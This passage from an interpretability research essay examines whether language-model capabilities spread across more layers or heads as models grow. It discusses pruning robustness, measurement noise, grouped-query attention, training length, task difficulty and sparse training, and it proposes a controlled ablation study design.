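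Gromov and colleagues found that larger and deeper models generally tolerated more pruning. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) reports a similar pattern in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, after zero-ablating single blocks and swapping neighbouring ones without retraining. The models generally kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy, except that losing the first block was catastrophic. But one block is 8% of the blocks in GPT-2 small and 2% of those in GPT-2 XL, so deeper models would look more robust even if they had no more spare capacity. GPT-2 was also more robust than Pythia, which Lad and colleagues suggest may be because each of its blocks holds fewer parameters or because it was trained with dropout.

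Tolerance to losing a layer suggests, if anything, that a capability is concentrated rather than spread evenly. If 10 of 40 blocks have no effect on a task, the other 30 account for all of the effect, and the share can't exceed 60% even if those 30 are equally important. Removing a block would also be harmless if the capability depended on a single other block, or if the removed block and another could each supply it alone.

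The profile doesn't look even in these models. Lad and colleagues propose four overlapping stages: early blocks join word fragments into words and names, the next ones build up features of the text, later ones turn those features into predictions, and the last ones suppress unlikely candidates. Csordás and colleagues add that a block's importance depends on where the effect is measured. In Llama-3.1-70B, skipping a block in the second half had little effect on how the model processed later tokens, but late blocks mattered about as much as early ones for predicting the current token. A task with a one-word answer will therefore make late blocks look far more important than a measure based on later tokens would.

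Work from 2026 casts doubt on the idea that redundancy is a fixed property of a model. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) compared two tests of whether blocks are equivalent, one that copies a block's weights into another block's place and one that swaps the two blocks. In Qwen3-8B the tests gave different blocks to remove, and pruning based on the swap test did several times less damage than pruning based on the copy test. In Llama-3.1-8B both tests led to equally good pruning. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a study of vision models, cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that which blocks look redundant in Llama and Qwen models depends substantially on the objective used to find them. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) focuses on the performance that pruned models don't recover, even after a realistic amount of retraining, on tasks that require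 written reasoning.

Redundancy can raise or lower the count. When the most important components have backups, removing any one of them does less damage, so the profile is flatter and the count is higher. The count falls if the backups are for less important components, because a few irreplaceable ones then stand out at the top. The removal count is more informative here, since it should rise in both cases. Repeating the joint-removal test in each model controls for redundancy. If joint damage exceeds the sum of the individual effects by a growing factor as models get larger, redundancy is increasing.

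### Effects that sink towards measurement noise

A robust model has small individual effects, and small effects are hard to measure. Suppose removing one block from a 12-block model changes 4% of the answers to 1,000 questions and lowers accuracy by 2.4 points. The standard error of that loss is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{1000}} = 0.63 \text{ points}$$

so the effect is nearly four times its error. In a 48-block model whose blocks each do a quarter as much, removing one changes 1% of the answers and lowers accuracy by 0.6 points. The standard error falls only to 0.32 points, and the effect is less than twice its error. The deeper model needs four times as many questions for the same precision.

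If both models are tested on the same questions, the deeper model's profile looks more like noise. Its share moves towards 50% if the count uses absolute values, or towards about 25% if it drops negative effects. As models grow, an ability that really depends on 10% of the components would therefore seem to spread, while one that depends on 65% would seem to concentrate.

Running the sweep separately on two halves of the questions in every model shows whether measurement noise grows with model size. If the rank correlation between the two sets of component effects falls with size, the counts are not comparable, and the larger models need enough extra questions to make the correlations match. This check matters for the semantic-role results because the largest single effects halved between the smallest and largest custom models, while the counts stayed close to what noise alone would produce.

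### Greater specialisation

A larger model may also have room for components that each do only one job, while components in a smaller model each do several. If so, the share should fall, and the count might too.

There is little direct evidence. Bair and colleagues found that two maths tests depend on some of the same heads in the 3B and 8B Llama models but not in the 1B model, which is suggestive at best. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that as protein language models grow, the effect of skipping a block becomes more concentrated in the early and middle blocks, while many late blocks hardly matter. But this result concerns the general processing of proteins rather than a specific capability, and in ProGen3, a sparse mixture-of-experts model, the difference between blocks did not grow with size.

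The first and last blocks are clearly special. Garcia found that for more than a third of all pairs of blocks in GPT-2 Medium, copying one block over the other changed the predictions by less than 0.1 nats on average. For every pair that included the first or last block, the change exceeded 2 nats. But two special blocks are a smaller share of a deeper model, so the share can fall steeply even if those blocks do the same thing at every size, as the 22-block example shows. Special end blocks therefore don't mean that specialisation grows with size.

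Measuring how ablating the top components affects other tasks separates these cases. If specialisation is growing, the top components' effects on the target task should stay about as large in larger models, while their effects on unrelated tasks and ordinary text shrink. If the same end blocks rank highest for every task, they are general-purpose components. The best way to look for specialisation is to compare models of the same depth but different widths, because extra width adds capacity without making each layer's step smaller.

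### Shared key-value heads

Grouped-query attention can distort a trend even within one model family, because the groups change with model size. Hu and colleagues give the number of heads in each attention layer of Qwen2.5, and the last two columns are calculated from their numbers.

| Model | Query heads per layer | Key-value heads per layer | Query heads lost with one key-value head | Share of the layer |
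|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 12 | 2 | 6 | 50% |
| 7B | 28 | 4 | 7 | 25% |
| 14B | 40 | 8 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 32B | 40 | 8 | 5 | 12.5% |

Ablating one key-value head removes half of an attention layer in the smallest model and an eighth in the two largest. A count of key-value heads would probably be higher in the 14B model than in the 1.5B model for this reason alone, and a researcher might mistake the increase for the ability spreading.

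Removing whole attention layers avoids the problem, and so does zeroing the output of one query head at a time. Neither method shows whether sharing keys and values changes how a model distributes computation across its components, though Venkatesh's low counts for Qwen would imply that it does. Nobody seems to have tested two models that differ only in whether they share keys and values.

### Length of training

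Developers often train every model in a family on the same amount of text, so the larger models see fewer tokens per parameter. Llama 2 models trained on about 2 trillion tokens, which is nearly 290 tokens per parameter for the 7B model and 29 for the 70B model. Gromov and colleagues suggest this difference as one reason why the larger models lose less performance when blocks are removed. A small model trained on that much text may have had to use all its parameters.

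The amount of training changes these measurements. Yao and colleagues found that the number of neurons needed for subject-verb agreement fell steeply during the training of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, long after the models had learned the task. Garcia followed Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B through training and found that the gap between the two equivalence tests also grew from start to end. If counts generally fall with training, comparing models trained on the same number of tokens will overstate how much an ability spreads with size, because the largest models are the furthest from fully trained.

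Training checkpoints help separate the effect of model size from the effect of training. A researcher can compare models after the same number of tokens per parameter, at the same prediction loss, and at the end of training. A trend that appears only at the end of training may have little to do with size. However, the learning rate is still high at intermediate checkpoints, so these models may be less settled than fully trained ones with the same loss.

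### Task difficulty relative to the model

The same question is harder for a small model than for a large one, so measuring ablation effects by accuracy can make an ability look more concentrated in the large model when only the margin has changed. Suppose the right answer's logit leads by 1 in a small model and by 4 in a large one, and that removing any one of ten components lowers the lead by 1.5. Each of the ten removals produces a wrong answer in the small model, but none does in the large model, where accuracy detects only components whose removal lowers the lead by more than 4.

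One might also expect hard problems to use more of the model. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a "depth score", the average position of the blocks weighted by their importance $e_l$:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

In Llama-3.1-70B, the depth score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of steps in a chain of factual questions. Hu and colleagues found little change in effective depth from HellaSwag to GSM8K to competition maths. But these measures describe where the important blocks are, not how many there are. In a 40-block model, one vital block at position 20 gives a depth score of 20, and forty equally important blocks give 20.5. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that models use deeper blocks for harder problems, but they don't show whether harder problems need more components. Training may also matter, since small transformers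 that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths did use more depth for later steps of a calculation.

Researchers can control for difficulty by scoring the right answer's lead over the wrong answers instead of accuracy, and by using two sets of questions. One set contains questions that every model answers correctly. The other is chosen separately for each model so that the average lead is the same across models. If the trend with model size differs between the two sets, difficulty is part of the explanation.

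### Training models to use fewer components

Two experiments show that training can concentrate an ability without a loss of performance, which suggests that abilities do not spread simply because a model is large.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continued training finished models with a penalty on every connection through which one token attends to another. A constraint kept the prediction loss near its original value. In GPT-2 small, the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50, and the average head used 0.22% of its possible connections after training. In OLMo-7B, the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29, with 0.44% of connections in use.

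They then ranked the heads and kept the top ones until they accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a prompt that repeats a string of letters, the original GPT-2 small needed 61 of its 144 heads (42%) and the retrained version needed 9 (6%). Across all the tasks and both models, the retrained versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads on tests of this kind. Retraining didn't change the number of heads in each model and barely changed the loss, so an ability can occupy fewer heads than it does in an ordinary model of the same size and nearly the same loss.

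The figures of 61 and 9 come from one prompt, and the ratio was smaller on most other tasks. The counts cover only attention, so some of the computation may have moved into the MLP layers. Draye and colleagues also tried both zeros and averages as replacements and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit for each model.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI's researchers trained models on Python code from scratch, with as few as one weight in a thousand nonzero. The sixteenfold reduction in circuit size refers to connections between single neurons and channels, not to heads or layers. Thorough tests showed that each circuit performed its task with everything else fixed at its average, and that removing the circuit from an otherwise intact model severely damaged performance. The complete circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has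 12 nodes and 9 connections.

When the researchers enlarged a model but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its prediction loss improved and its circuits shrank. Whether this holds at the scale of current models is unknown, because they could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits understandable. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still lists unstable training and poor scalability as the method's main limitations.

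Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) report a related result for models that make predictions from tables of data. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, they trained a single block to run repeatedly, and it performed about as well as a six-block model with five times as many parameters. The repeated block may not have used less computation, but it did not need six different sets of weights.

These experiments make it likely that the training objective matters, since ordinary training doesn't push a model to use few components. They don't identify which cause spreads abilities across many components in ordinary models.

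### A design for a fair comparison

No published comparison separates the eight causes, but one of moderate size could separate most of them. It would use a single model family, trained on the same data at every combination of three depths (6, 12 and 24 blocks) and three widths (512, 1,024 and 2,048). A block of width $m$ has about $12m^2$ parameters, so the nine models would range from 19 million to 1.2 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. Heads should have the same width in every model, so that wider models have more of them, and should not share keys or values. Three random seeds per model would make 27 training runs. All should use the same number of tokens per parameter, with checkpoints saved so that models can also be compared at equal loss.

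The tasks should be ones that even the smallest model does well, such as copying and subject-verb agreement, plus at least one that only the larger models can do, which the researcher analyses separately. Every model gets the same questions, scored by the lead $S$ of the right answer's logit over a wrong one. Dividing each effect by the intact model's lead puts all models on one scale:

$$e(c) = \frac{S_{\text{intact}} - S_{\text{without } c}}{S_{\text{intact}}}$$

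The scaling makes the sum of the effects meaningful without changing the count or the share. A sum far below 1 suggests redundancy, and a sum far above 1 suggests components that work in series.

Zeroing the output of each attention and MLP layer once in all 27 models takes 756 sweeps through the questions, and replacing each output with its average instead takes another 756. This is little compute compared with training the models. Ablating single attention heads in both ways would add about 14,000 sweeps. Deeper models should be tested on more questions, so that the rankings from two halves of the data agree equally well in every model.

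The main analysis then fits one equation to the interpolated counts of layers:

$$\log K_{80} = a + \alpha \log \ell + \beta \log m$$

If the same work is divided among more layers, $\alpha$ should be near 1 and $\beta$ near 0. If the ability depends on a fixed number of layers at every size, both should be near 0. A negative $\beta$ would mean that wider models concentrate the ability in fewer layers, as expected under specialisation. Pure noise also gives an $\alpha$ near 1, so the fit is weak evidence unless the measured counts are clearly below those of simulated noise with the same number of components.

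To account for redundancy, the researcher removes layers jointly in each model: first the top-ranked 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of layers, then random sets with the same number of attention and MLP layers from the same part of the model, and finally runs of neighbouring blocks that cover equal fractions of the depth. The report should include the individual effects and the full cumulative curve for every model and seed. A claim that an ability spreads or concentrates with size should hold for thresholds from 50% to 90% and under both replacements, and the difference between sizes should exceed the difference between seeds.

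Existing Pythia models can be used to test the effect of width without new training. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 24 blocks, and Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B both have 32, so each pair varies width at a fixed depth, with the same training data. A pair that varies only in depth would have to be trained.
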